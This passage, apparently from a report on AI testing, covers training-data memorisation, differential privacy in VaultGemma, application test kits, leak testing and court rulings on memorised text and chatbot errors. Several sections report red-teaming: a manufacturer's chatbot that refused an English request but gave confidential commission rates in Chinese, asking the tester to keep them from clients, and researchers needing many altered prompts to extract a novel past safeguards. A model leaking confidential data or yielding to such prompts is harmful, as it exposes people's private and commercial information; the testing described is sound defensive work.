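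Luo and colleagues measured such clues by finding the longest run of characters that a detail shares with the prompt and dividing its length by the length of the detail. If the prompt contains the fax number 0161 496 0123 and the detail is the phone number 0161 496 0124, the overlap is 10 of 11 digits, or 0.91. They gave models the 100 tokens that came before real contact details in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

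The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the model completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the recovery rate fell to almost zero. As a negative control, they tested details that were not in the training data, and the models completed some of those too when the clues were strong.

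They conclude that earlier studies overestimated memorisation. This is convincing for addresses made from a person's name, but their method can undercount. A model may have memorised anna.berg@example.com even though someone could have guessed it, and the method misses this because it excludes every prompt that mentions Anna Berg. Makhlouf and colleagues also recovered hundreds of real addresses using blank headers, which contained no clues about particular people. Some of these may be guesses based on Enron's usual format, but guessing alone does not easily explain the sharp rise with repetition.

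A tester with enough resources can settle the question by running the same prompts on a matching model trained without the plumber's number. If only the model trained on the number produces it reliably, that model has memorised it.

### Correct inferences about people

The plumber loses privacy whether the model remembered the number or guessed it. A model may also reveal other personal facts without having memorised them. Suppose someone writes anonymously about a tram line closing, a twenty-year school reunion and a run of night shifts on a ward. A model might infer the person's city, approximate age and occupation from these clues, and an abusive former partner could use the answer to find them.

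A tester can measure this ability by giving a model text from people whose details are known and scoring its guesses. Makhlouf and colleagues did this with invented people, giving half credit for answers that were right but imprecise. Larger models within the same family were generally more accurate, but size did not reliably predict accuracy across families. Llama-2-13B, for example, did substantially worse than several smaller models.

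Extraction and membership tests would not detect this risk, because it exists even if the person's text was never in the training data. For the same reason, removing duplicates or training with differential privacy would not prevent it.

### VaultGemma's privacy guarantee

Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in mid-2024 for *We are not Future-ready*. Most knew of technical privacy protections, but few had adopted any beyond methods such as anonymisation. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a rare example of a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token collection as the earlier Gemma 2.

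The training program calculates a separate weight update for each sequence of 1,024 tokens and shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the updates and adds random noise, which masks the effect of any one sequence. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the tiny δ, this means one sequence can multiply the probability of any output by at most e², or about 7.4.

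The guarantee also means that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, no membership test can find more than about 7.4% of the member sequences. That is close to the top result for fine-tuned models above, so the guarantee permits about as much leakage as those tests detected. But it covers every possible test, including ones not yet invented.

The guarantee protects a single sequence, which may be part of a long document or several short documents joined together. Each copy of a sequence counts as a separate unit, and the guarantee weakens with each one. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. For a sequence with seven copies, the limit rises from 7.4 to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too high to give any practical protection.

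In Google's announcement of its VaultGemma model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact found in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where developers can tell which data belong to which user.

### Memorisation that remained

Google ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma with about a million training passages. The model reproduced none of them, even when the test allowed differences of up to 10%. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation.

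That test drew passages from across the training data, so it probably included few that appear there many times. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in The Pile. They don't have VaultGemma's training data, but text that common is likely to be in it.

| Model | Exact match, one attempt | Up to 10% different, one attempt |
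|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. These results are consistent with its guarantee, which offers little protection to text with many copies. Much heavily copied text is public, so the results don't mean that 7.6% of private records are recoverable. VaultGemma's lower rate suggests that the noise helped, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the noise, because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large and Llama 3.2 1B had different training data.

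Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. They matched details in two of the answers to real people by searching the web. They acknowledge that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. Confirming through a web search that a person exists does not show that the model trained on that person's details.

### The cost in accuracy

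VaultGemma is much less capable than a similar model trained without noise. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

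General knowledge suffered most, as one would expect if noise hides facts that appear only a few times. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar loss when models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics. Existing articles on those topics supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma did only about as well as GPT-2, even though all the existing articles were newer than GPT-2's training data and were probably in VaultGemma's.

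Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it. GPT-2 trained with ε at 13 or below failed to learn even facts it had processed 900 times. This result does not carry over to VaultGemma, which has a stricter ε but still learned some general knowledge. Each of VaultGemma's weight updates combined about 518,000 sequences, so patterns shared by many of them could outweigh the noise. Combining so many sequences took a lot of computation. The whole run processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the collection.

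A developer can instead apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. If the plumber's number was already in the pretraining data, the model may still disclose it. A hospital that buys a "private" model therefore needs to know which stage of training the guarantee covers.

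## Application test kits and what follows a failed test

A company that builds a chatbot on another company's language model can't change how the model was trained, but it can test the chatbot. IMDA's Starter Kit, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing such applications before they go live. It draws on tests involving more than 30 companies and a consultation with over 60. It covers hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

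In outline, an organisation using the kit works through these steps:

1. It chooses the risks that matter for its application and sets a threshold, or pass mark, for each.
2. It tests the whole application from the outside, as a user would encounter it.
3. It tests the components, such as the document search, the filters and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.
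4. It compares the results with the thresholds, examines the failures, decides on repairs and tests again.

### Choosing risks and setting thresholds

Testers choose which risks to test for by first considering how people will use the application. IMDA's example is a hospital's internal chatbot that summarises medical histories and advises on how urgently patients need care. The summaries could omit an illness or invent one, and the advice could be worse for some groups of patients, so IMDA prioritises inaccuracy and bias. It considers leakage less of a concern because outsiders can't use the chatbot, but still recommends a small test for it.

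For the size of a test, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts on a narrow topic and 100 to 200 on a wider one. Rare failures need far more. IMDA estimates that detecting a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies, with 99.99% confidence, takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That is too low. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

which is only 63% for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. The correction strengthens IMDA's own argument that organisations should supplement fixed question sets with red teaming, in which testers adapt their prompts to the application's replies.

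IMDA sets no universal pass mark because the same error does more damage in some applications than in others. An invented fact is harmless in a poem but could injure a patient if it came from a medical chatbot. Each organisation therefore sets its own thresholds before testing, so that it can't fit them to the results. For the worst outcomes, such as illegal content, IMDA recommends a "hard gate" that allows no failures at all. For other outcomes, an organisation can require the application to do at least as well as its previous version, a competing product or the people who used to do the work.

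Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two approaches. It offers 1,600 prompts and has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses and still meet it. A single serious failure, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

An organisation may adjust a threshold after testing if it documents its reasons. This flexibility is sensible, but it means a customer learns very little from the claim "passed the Starter Kit tests" without knowing the thresholds.

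### Questions inside and outside the application's subject

The organisation tests for hallucination within an application's subject by writing questions with expected answers. These include common questions and ones where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as questions about the dose of a medicine. For long answers, IMDA recommends checking each claim separately, as FActScore does, and measuring completeness, the share of the expected claims that the answer includes.

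When there is no fixed answer to compare with, for instance because a company often changes its staff policies, the tester checks whether the answer is grounded in the current policy document. For summaries, IMDA also suggests measuring length, because a summary that copies the entire source would get full marks for grounding and completeness.

An application should decline to answer questions outside its subject. The difficult cases are close to the boundary, such as asking a flight-booking application to reserve a hotel. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, tests a related problem. It generates questions from an organisation's documents, removes the information needed to answer one of them, and checks whether the model answers anyway. A filter for irrelevant questions won't help because the question is still on topic, so the model itself has to detect that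 the information is missing.

When an application searches documents, a wrong answer can have two causes. IMDA compares the application to a student in an open-book exam, who may turn to the wrong chapter or misread the right one. To tell the causes apart, the tester records which passages the search returned and measures what share of the necessary passages it found. The tester separately checks whether the answer follows from the returned passages.

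### The Singapore Airlines search assistant

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the testing company's work with IMDA and Singapore Airlines to test an assistant that answers travel questions on the airline's public website. The assistant searches the airline's own documents, not the wider web. After considering the existing safeguards, the partners chose to focus on inaccurate and incomplete answers, because wrong information about travel requirements could cause financial losses.

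The test had 2,800 questions. A program generated about two-thirds of them, along with their answers. The rest were the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. Language models compared the assistant's answers with the reference answers claim by claim.

Suppose travellers need a visa and a passport valid for six months, but the assistant mentions only the visa. Its precision is 100%, but its recall, which IMDA calls completeness, is 50%. A grounding check alone would miss the omission, because the documents support everything the assistant said. The developer can't tell from the precision and recall scores why the passport rule is missing. If the search failed to find the relevant page, the developer needs to improve it. If the search found the page, the fault is in how the model wrote the answer.

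Resaro and the airline did not publish the assistant's scores. The recall of 0.95 in their account only illustrates what such a number means. The case therefore shows that the method is practical, but not how accurate the assistant is. Resaro's suggested improvements for future tests include asking each question several times and giving important claims more weight, so that leaving out a visa requirement lowers the score more than leaving out a minor detail.

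Some repairs don't change the model. GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, now highlights paragraphs with weak support in the source and names that appear only in the summary. Its developers added these features after testing. The highlights may not lower the hallucination rate, but they make errors easier for a lawyer to notice.

### Testing for leaks

The kit recommends no core benchmark for leakage because a reply that is a leak in one application may be correct in another. A bank's internal chatbot may properly give an employee the account number of the customer they are serving, but the customer's home address may be irrelevant to the task. The bank's public chatbot should not disclose either to a stranger.

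The organisation therefore has to write its own tests, mostly about particular records the application can access. It can also plant made-up markers, called canary phrases, in those records, much as a developer can plant random secrets in training data.

IMDA suggests measuring three things:

- **Disclosure rate by data type.** An application may protect phone numbers well but reveal its system prompt.
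- **Effort.** A leak in reply to a simple question is more worrying than one that takes a long conversation to produce.
- **False refusals.** An application that refuses everything leaks nothing, but it is useless, so the tests should include legitimate requests.

IMDA also recommends counting replies in which the application tries to disclose information but gets it wrong. If a chatbot agrees to provide a customer's address and invents one, its safeguards have failed even though it has not leaked the real address. A simple program can recognise a phone number by its format, but a language model or a person is usually needed to notice that a reply indirectly reveals somebody's illness.

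### Safeguards that passed in English and failed in Chinese

AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports on a chatbot that helps a manufacturer's employees find product specifications and solve technical problems. The firm had trained its model further for use in Chinese and English. Vulcan, a commercial testing platform, ran over 800 tests in each language.

Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in Chinese. In one case, the chatbot refused an English request for confidential commission rates. When the tester repeated the request in Chinese, the chatbot supplied figures and asked the tester not to share them with clients.

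The case study doesn't give the two success rates, so the gap is harder to assess. With 800 tests in each language, a rise from 5% to 10% would almost never happen by chance, but a rise from 1% to 2% could. The comparison also covers failures other than leaks, such as harmful content. Still, the commission example shows that a refusal in English does not guarantee a refusal in Chinese.

The manufacturer's document search made the chatbot more accurate but also gave it more information it could leak. The recommended fixes were to mask highly confidential information before adding documents to the search index and to check each user's right to see a document. These matter even though only employees used the chatbot, because their access rights differ. The volume of tests triggered the firm's defences against cyberattacks and temporarily shut down the connection to the chatbot.

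A low leak rate can also mean that the assistant didn't understand the attacks. *Jingjai*, a case study from the technology arm of the Thai bank KASIKORNBANK, describes 1,276 tests of a staff assistant in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. They succeeded less often in Romanised Thai, but only because the assistant didn't fully understand it. Vulcan had checked the assistant's basic ability in all four formats beforehand, so a brief language check can miss this problem. A tester needs to compare the leak rate with the assistant's success on ordinary questions in the same language.

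### What AILuminate grades

The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA owns, provides a free testing toolkit called Moonshot. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, written for an earlier version of the kit, lists only one available test for data disclosure, a set of 100 privacy prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. These prompts can test how a chatbot responds to improper requests in general, but can't show whether it protects a particular organisation's records.

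AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which grades general-purpose chatbots on their replies to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. The official test has 1,000 confidential prompts in each category. A reply violates the privacy standard if it contains sensitive, non-public information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security, and the intellectual-property standard if it may infringe someone's rights.

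Neither category measures memorisation, because the test does not compare replies with the model's training data. A model could have memorised thousands of private phone numbers and still get an excellent privacy grade by refusing the test prompts. The graders, a panel of language models, also cannot check whether a card number in a reply is real or invented, because they do not have the training data.

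A system's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the standard. All but the top grade depend on dividing this score by that of a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion weights and are relatively open, then uses the worse of their two scores. If they violate the standard in 1.6% and 2% of replies, the reference score is 2%, and the grades are:

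| Grade | Score relative to the reference | Violating replies, if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Not used: 0.1% or less in absolute terms | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times | Over 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to below 3 times | From 3% to below 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

A system can therefore get a lower grade without changing. A system that violates the standard in 1.6% of replies is Good when the reference is 2%, but only Fair if better small models bring the reference down to 1%. The changing reference encourages developers to keep improving, but it also makes a grade hard to interpret without its date.

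The overall grade can also hide a weakness in one category. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the privacy prompts and no others. That is 100 violations in 12,000 replies, or 0.83%. With a reference of 2%, its overall grade is Very Good, but if the privacy reference is also 2%, its privacy grade is Poor. The category grades are also approximate, because a violation counts under the prompt's category whatever kind of harm the reply contains.

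Ghosh and colleagues consider grader errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the panel of graders to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many acceptable replies. The reference score has the same bias, which partly cancels the effect, but a system's margin of error can still span more than one grade.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models received Good or Very Good ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under standard use, and that all the models tested did worse against prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. AILuminate can help a developer choose a model, but the developer still has to test the application, because connecting a well-graded model to customer records creates a risk that the benchmark does not measure.

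### From six leaks to their causes

Suppose the hardware shop from the earlier example tests its chatbot before launch. The chatbot searches product guides and customer records, and it has a filter that is supposed to remove private phone numbers from replies. The shop sets three thresholds:

- no disclosure of a customer's contact details to anyone else
- a true leak rate below 1% across all sensitive data, with 95% confidence
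- refusal of no more than 5% of legitimate requests.

Testers then make 200 requests for information the person asking has no right to see. The chatbot leaks information in 6 of them, or 3%.

IMDA recommends reporting a confidence interval, which shows how far the result might differ from the true rate. For a small percentage, a suitable choice is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

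Here p is 0.03, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of 1.4% to 6.4%. This range applies to requests like those in the test, assuming they are independent. The test does not show that 3% of ordinary customers' conversations would contain a leak.

| Type of data | Tests | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' contact details | 80 | 5 |
| Order histories | 60 | 0 |
| Supplier prices | 40 | 0 |
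| The chatbot's system prompt | 20 | 1 |

The application fails the hard gate because it leaked contact details five times, regardless of the confidence interval. The 60 tests for order histories found no leaks, but that result is still compatible with a true leak rate of almost 5%.

To find the causes, the developer removes one component at a time, which engineers call ablation testing. If a leak stops when the developer disconnects a source of information, that source was probably responsible. Replies vary between runs, so the developer tries each of the six prompts 20 times in each set-up. Twenty runs almost always catch a prompt that leaks half the time, but they have about a one in eight chance of missing a prompt that leaks 10% of the time.

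| Set-up | Prompts that still leak |
|---|---|
| Complete application | 6 |
| Customer records disconnected | 2 |
| All document search turned off | 2 |
| System prompt removed | 5 |
| Output filter turned off | 6 |

Four of the leaks came from the customer records. A fifth disclosed the system prompt, so that leak does not occur when there is no system prompt. The remaining leak is the plumber's phone number, which the chatbot gives even without access to any documents, so the model has either memorised or guessed it.

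The filter made no difference to these six prompts, but it may be stopping other leaks. The developer therefore repeats all 200 tests without it and finds 19 leaks instead of 6, so the filter was useful but incomplete. The developer then tests the filter separately on the leaked replies and finds that it misses phone numbers with dots between the digits.

Removing one component at a time can miss a leak that has two sources. The plumber is also a customer, so the plumber's number is in both the shop's records and the model's weights. Disconnecting the records doesn't stop the leak, which could suggest that the records are safe. To check, the developer replaces the number in the records with an invented one. If the chatbot gives the invented number to a stranger, the records are leaking too.

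### Who can make each repair

| Cause | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns customer records to anyone | Check each user's access rights; mask contact details before indexing | Application developer, using access rules that the shop sets |
| The filter misses some number formats | Add the missing formats | Application developer |
| The system prompt contains confidential details | Remove them from the prompt | Application developer |
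| The model has memorised a phone number | Block it with the filter or choose another model | Application developer |
| | Retrain or adjust the model | Model provider |
| | Remove the number or its duplicates before training | Provider's data team |

If an outside firm built the chatbot, the shop can decide who should see customer records but may depend on that firm to enforce the decision. The test record should therefore name who is responsible for mitigating each cause. Making one person responsible for fixing every leak would leave out the model provider, whose model was the source of one of them.

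Access checks are better than a filter for the four leaks from customer records because they keep the data from reaching the model, whereas a filter has to recognise the information in whatever form the model writes it. IMDA also considers it most effective to catch sensitive data before it reaches the application.

### What the retest must show

The developer first repeats the six failed prompts many times, then reruns the original 200 tests. This can confirm that the known leaks are fixed, but a filter adjusted to those prompts may still fail on others, so the retest also needs new prompts in every language that customers use.

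If the chatbot leaked twice in 200 new tests, down from six times, the improvement could easily be luck. With an unchanged leak rate and eight leaks in total, two or fewer would fall in the retest about one time in seven. No leaks in 200 tests would be stronger evidence, but still not enough to meet the shop's 1% threshold. As with extraction tests, meeting that threshold takes about 300 new tests with no leaks, or 473 with one. The hard gate allows no leak of contact details, however many tests the shop runs.

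Suppose the repaired chatbot leaks nothing in 300 new tests. The shop also tries 100 legitimate requests, and the chatbot refuses 14, compared with 3 before the repair. The improved filter is blocking every phone number, including the shop's own. The chatbot now refuses more requests than the threshold allows, so the developer changes the filter to allow the shop's published numbers. The developer then runs both sets of tests again, because an exception in a filter can create a new leak.

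Even after an application passes, IMDA recommends repeating the tests when there is a significant change, such as a new model or system prompt, and running a smaller selection at regular intervals. Users' complaints may also reveal situations that the original tests missed. If the shop replaced its model to get rid of the plumber's number, it would need to repeat the hallucination tests as well.

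### Memorisation in the underlying model

The Starter Kit lists memorised training text as one way an application can acquire sensitive information, but it has only one short paragraph of advice on testing for leaks from the model itself. In that paragraph, it says that developers usually rely on controls in the application, because retraining, adjusting or replacing the model is difficult and may not be possible for them.

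That advice is reasonable for the plumber's number. A filter can detect a phone number without information about its source, but to detect a private letter that the model reproduces, the developer needs a copy of the letter or some other sign that it is private.

The kit suggests giving an application an extract from its training data to see whether it continues the text, as extraction tests do. Testers need to know what the training data contain to do this, and a shop that rents a model usually doesn't know. The shop's testers found the plumber's number only because the plumber was a customer. The old club directories may list hundreds of other people whose names the testers would have no reason to try.

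The developer also can't do anything about the forty directory pages. The kit doesn't count duplicates in the training data, and an application developer generally couldn't count them either. The developer can block the number in its own chatbot, but any other application built on the same model may still disclose it. It can also report the leak, ask the provider for repetition counts and extraction results, and choose another model if the answers are poor. Whether the provider has to respond depends on the contract and the law.

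A developer has more control over the text it uses for fine-tuning. The manufacturer, for example, fine-tuned its own version of a model, so before training it could search the text for duplicates, remove confidential details and plant canary phrases.

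## Who is held responsible: court rulings, official guidance and expert surveys

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for a model's memorised text and false statements. In copyright cases, it has mattered whether there was evidence that training text could be extracted from the model. Each of the early rulings on false answers concerned a single conversation rather than a measured error rate.

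### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

In November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. GEMA, which licenses the work of German songwriters and composers, had sued over nine songs. According to *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, an account by the law firm Bird & Bird, the songs included "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", and the models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

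According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that simple queries were enough to make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word. In its press release, the court explained that it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Extraction tests use a 50-token minimum to rule out coincidence, but the court judged only these particular songs and set no general length.

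Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court counted both the lyrics held in the model and the lyrics delivered to a user as reproductions. The court did not require anyone to identify which weights held which song. It was enough that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

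EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them. Meese reports that the court applied this exception to assembling training data but not to training the model.

A filter can stop a chatbot from displaying a song's lyrics, but it doesn't remove the copy in the model's weights. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. If a higher court upholds the order, a low extraction rate in the finished product will not be a complete defence, because the underlying model may still contain the text. GEMA's *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI* describes a different remedy, in which OpenAI would have bought a licence before training and operating ChatGPT.

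The court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI responsible because it operated the models, had trained them on the lyrics, and was responsible for their architecture and for what they memorised. The prompts were simple, so the model determined the specific content of the reply.

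That reasoning may not extend to every extraction. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 altered prompts to get past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards for the first Harry Potter novel, and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. A user who does this contributes much more to the result than one who asks for a song's lyrics. Ahmed and colleagues consider ease of reproduction important in these lawsuits, so a test report should include the number and type of prompts and the text recovered.

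According to Taylor Wessing, the court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that the chatbot had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI was therefore liable for lyrics its models had reproduced but not for misattributing altered ones. A hallucination test would penalise only the misattribution.

The judgment is not final, and the case summary lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, the law firm Härting expresses surprise that the Munich court did not refer the case to the European Court of Justice, which could have settled the question for the whole EU. The firm warns that rights holders can also seek injunctions and damages against companies that use AI systems. Such a company could stop using the model but could not remove a song from its weights.

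### Two American cases without substantial extraction

In June 2025, federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. Fair use is a defence in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, particularly when the new use has a different purpose from the original.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors showed the judge that the models could produce substantial parts of their books. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract training text yielded no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot had given users infringing copies.

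Richard Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in the Meta case. The test that extracted the first Harry Potter novel from a Meta model did not extract his *Sandman Slim*. The weak evidence in *Kadrey* therefore applies to the plaintiffs' books and is a poor guide to whether Meta's models memorise books in general.

Ahmed and colleagues extracted near-complete books from an Anthropic model, but too late for the result to be used in *Bartz*. The result does not mean that the *Bartz* plaintiffs would have won with better tests, because the model may not have memorised their books.

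The *Bartz* judge did rule against Anthropic on a different matter, its permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the resulting claims, which concerned how it obtained and kept the books, not memorisation.

An author who wants to rely on memorisation needs a test of their own book. One long match from the disputed title, preferably with a negative control and a record of every prompt, would help more than a publisher's average extraction rate across a thousand titles.

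### An airline's chatbot and a radio host

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for a false answer from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted this.

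Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$812 including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed.

The tribunal could decide the case without a hallucination rate because one saved conversation proved the error. A grounding test before launch could have found the error, because the correct rule was in a document that the airline controlled. The precedent is limited. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

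OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The journalist soon discovered the error and never published the claim. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual damage.

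These rulings apply different laws to different harms, so they do not establish a general rule that deployers, rather than providers, are liable for hallucinations. The setting still matters, because a customer can reasonably expect an airline's website to be right about its own fares, while the journalist was using a general chatbot that warned of errors, and he had the means to check its output. In a future negligence case, hallucination rates could help show whether a provider knew how often its model erred and how it responded.

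### Personal posts as training data

Courts may also have to rule on privacy before anyone can test the model. In May 2025, a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, and it took account of Meta's promises to let users object and to leave out direct identifiers such as their names and email addresses.

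The court decided this urgent application a few days before training was due to start. Its judgment ended the urgent proceedings but did not finally settle whether the training was lawful. Neither side could present extraction results because the trained model did not yet exist, so the court had to rely on a description of the safeguards. Only later tests could measure how well those safeguards worked. For example, removing the account holder's name would not remove a plumber's phone number that a customer had typed into a post.

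### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data, so whether it covers a model itself depends on whether the model's weights are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024.

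The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. An authority should consider two probabilities:

1. the probability that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
2. the probability that a user would obtain such data through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both must be insignificant for every person concerned, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board gives no percentage for "insignificant".

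Because the condition must hold for every person, a low average leak rate is a poor defence. Suppose a provider trained a model on details of a million people, and the model would disclose the details of 50 of them. The average leak rate is 0.005%, but the risk for those 50 is far from insignificant. If the provider tests a random sample of 1,000 people, it has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 50. It would do better to test the details repeated most often first, since Makhlouf and colleagues found that those leak most.

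The Board also lists evidence that authorities should examine, including how the provider chose and filtered its sources, whether it used methods like differential privacy, and how the model performed against known attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. A provider that has not documented its work may breach its duty of accountability even if its model leaks very little.

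If the model contains personal data, a deployer that takes on its own legal responsibility for using that data should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the provider developed the model lawfully. It can look for past findings against the provider and ask for documents. It usually can't inspect the training data, so its assessment depends heavily on what the provider is willing to disclose.

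The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so it can apply to hallucinations about people. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. The complaint is an allegation, not a ruling, but it shows why a duty to correct records is hard to apply to a model that generates a new guess each time.

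### Binding duties and voluntary commitments

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The official template for the summary covers data sources but not repetition counts. Most providers must also keep technical documentation that covers how they cleaned and filtered their data. A regulator could use this to ask about duplicates, but the public does not see it.

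The EU's voluntary code for these models has a copyright chapter, separate from its chapter on safety and security. Providers that sign it commit themselves to five measures:

- a written copyright policy
- collecting only content that they can lawfully access on the web
- respecting machine-readable refusals, such as instructions that tell crawlers to stay away
- reducing the risk that the model produces infringing copies
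- a contact point for complaints from rights holders.

The fourth measure is the closest to an extraction test. Signatories promise to use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing copies of training content and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. The measure applies whether they run the model in their own product or supply it to another firm. The chapter sets no maximum extraction rate and prescribes no test, so two signatories could meet the commitment with very different evidence.

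Providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and those that decline must do so in another way. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

In the United States, NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) recommends actions on all three measures. It calls hallucination "confabulation" and recommends checking the sources and citations in outputs before release and during use. To protect privacy, it recommends adversarial tests for leaked training data and membership inference. It also advises checking that training data have been deduplicated, particularly where they include synthetic text. The profile is voluntary and sets no pass marks. It links groups of actions to broad roles such as development and deployment, so each organisation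 still has to decide who is responsible.

| Text | Legal status | Addressed mainly to | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data | Records of lawful use, security and accuracy |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Guidance on a binding law | National privacy authorities | Extraction and membership tests, with documentation |
| AI Act | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models | Copyright policy, training summary, technical documentation |
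| Copyright chapter | Voluntary | Providers that sign | Safeguards against infringing output, complaints process |
| *Generative AI Profile* | Voluntary | Organisations that develop or use generative AI | Source checks, adversarial tests, deduplication checks |

Of the five, only NIST's profile specifically recommends checking for duplicates, and nobody has to follow it.

### What 272 experts thought

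The law sets out what people must do, which can differ from what specialists think they should do. To study specialists' views, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

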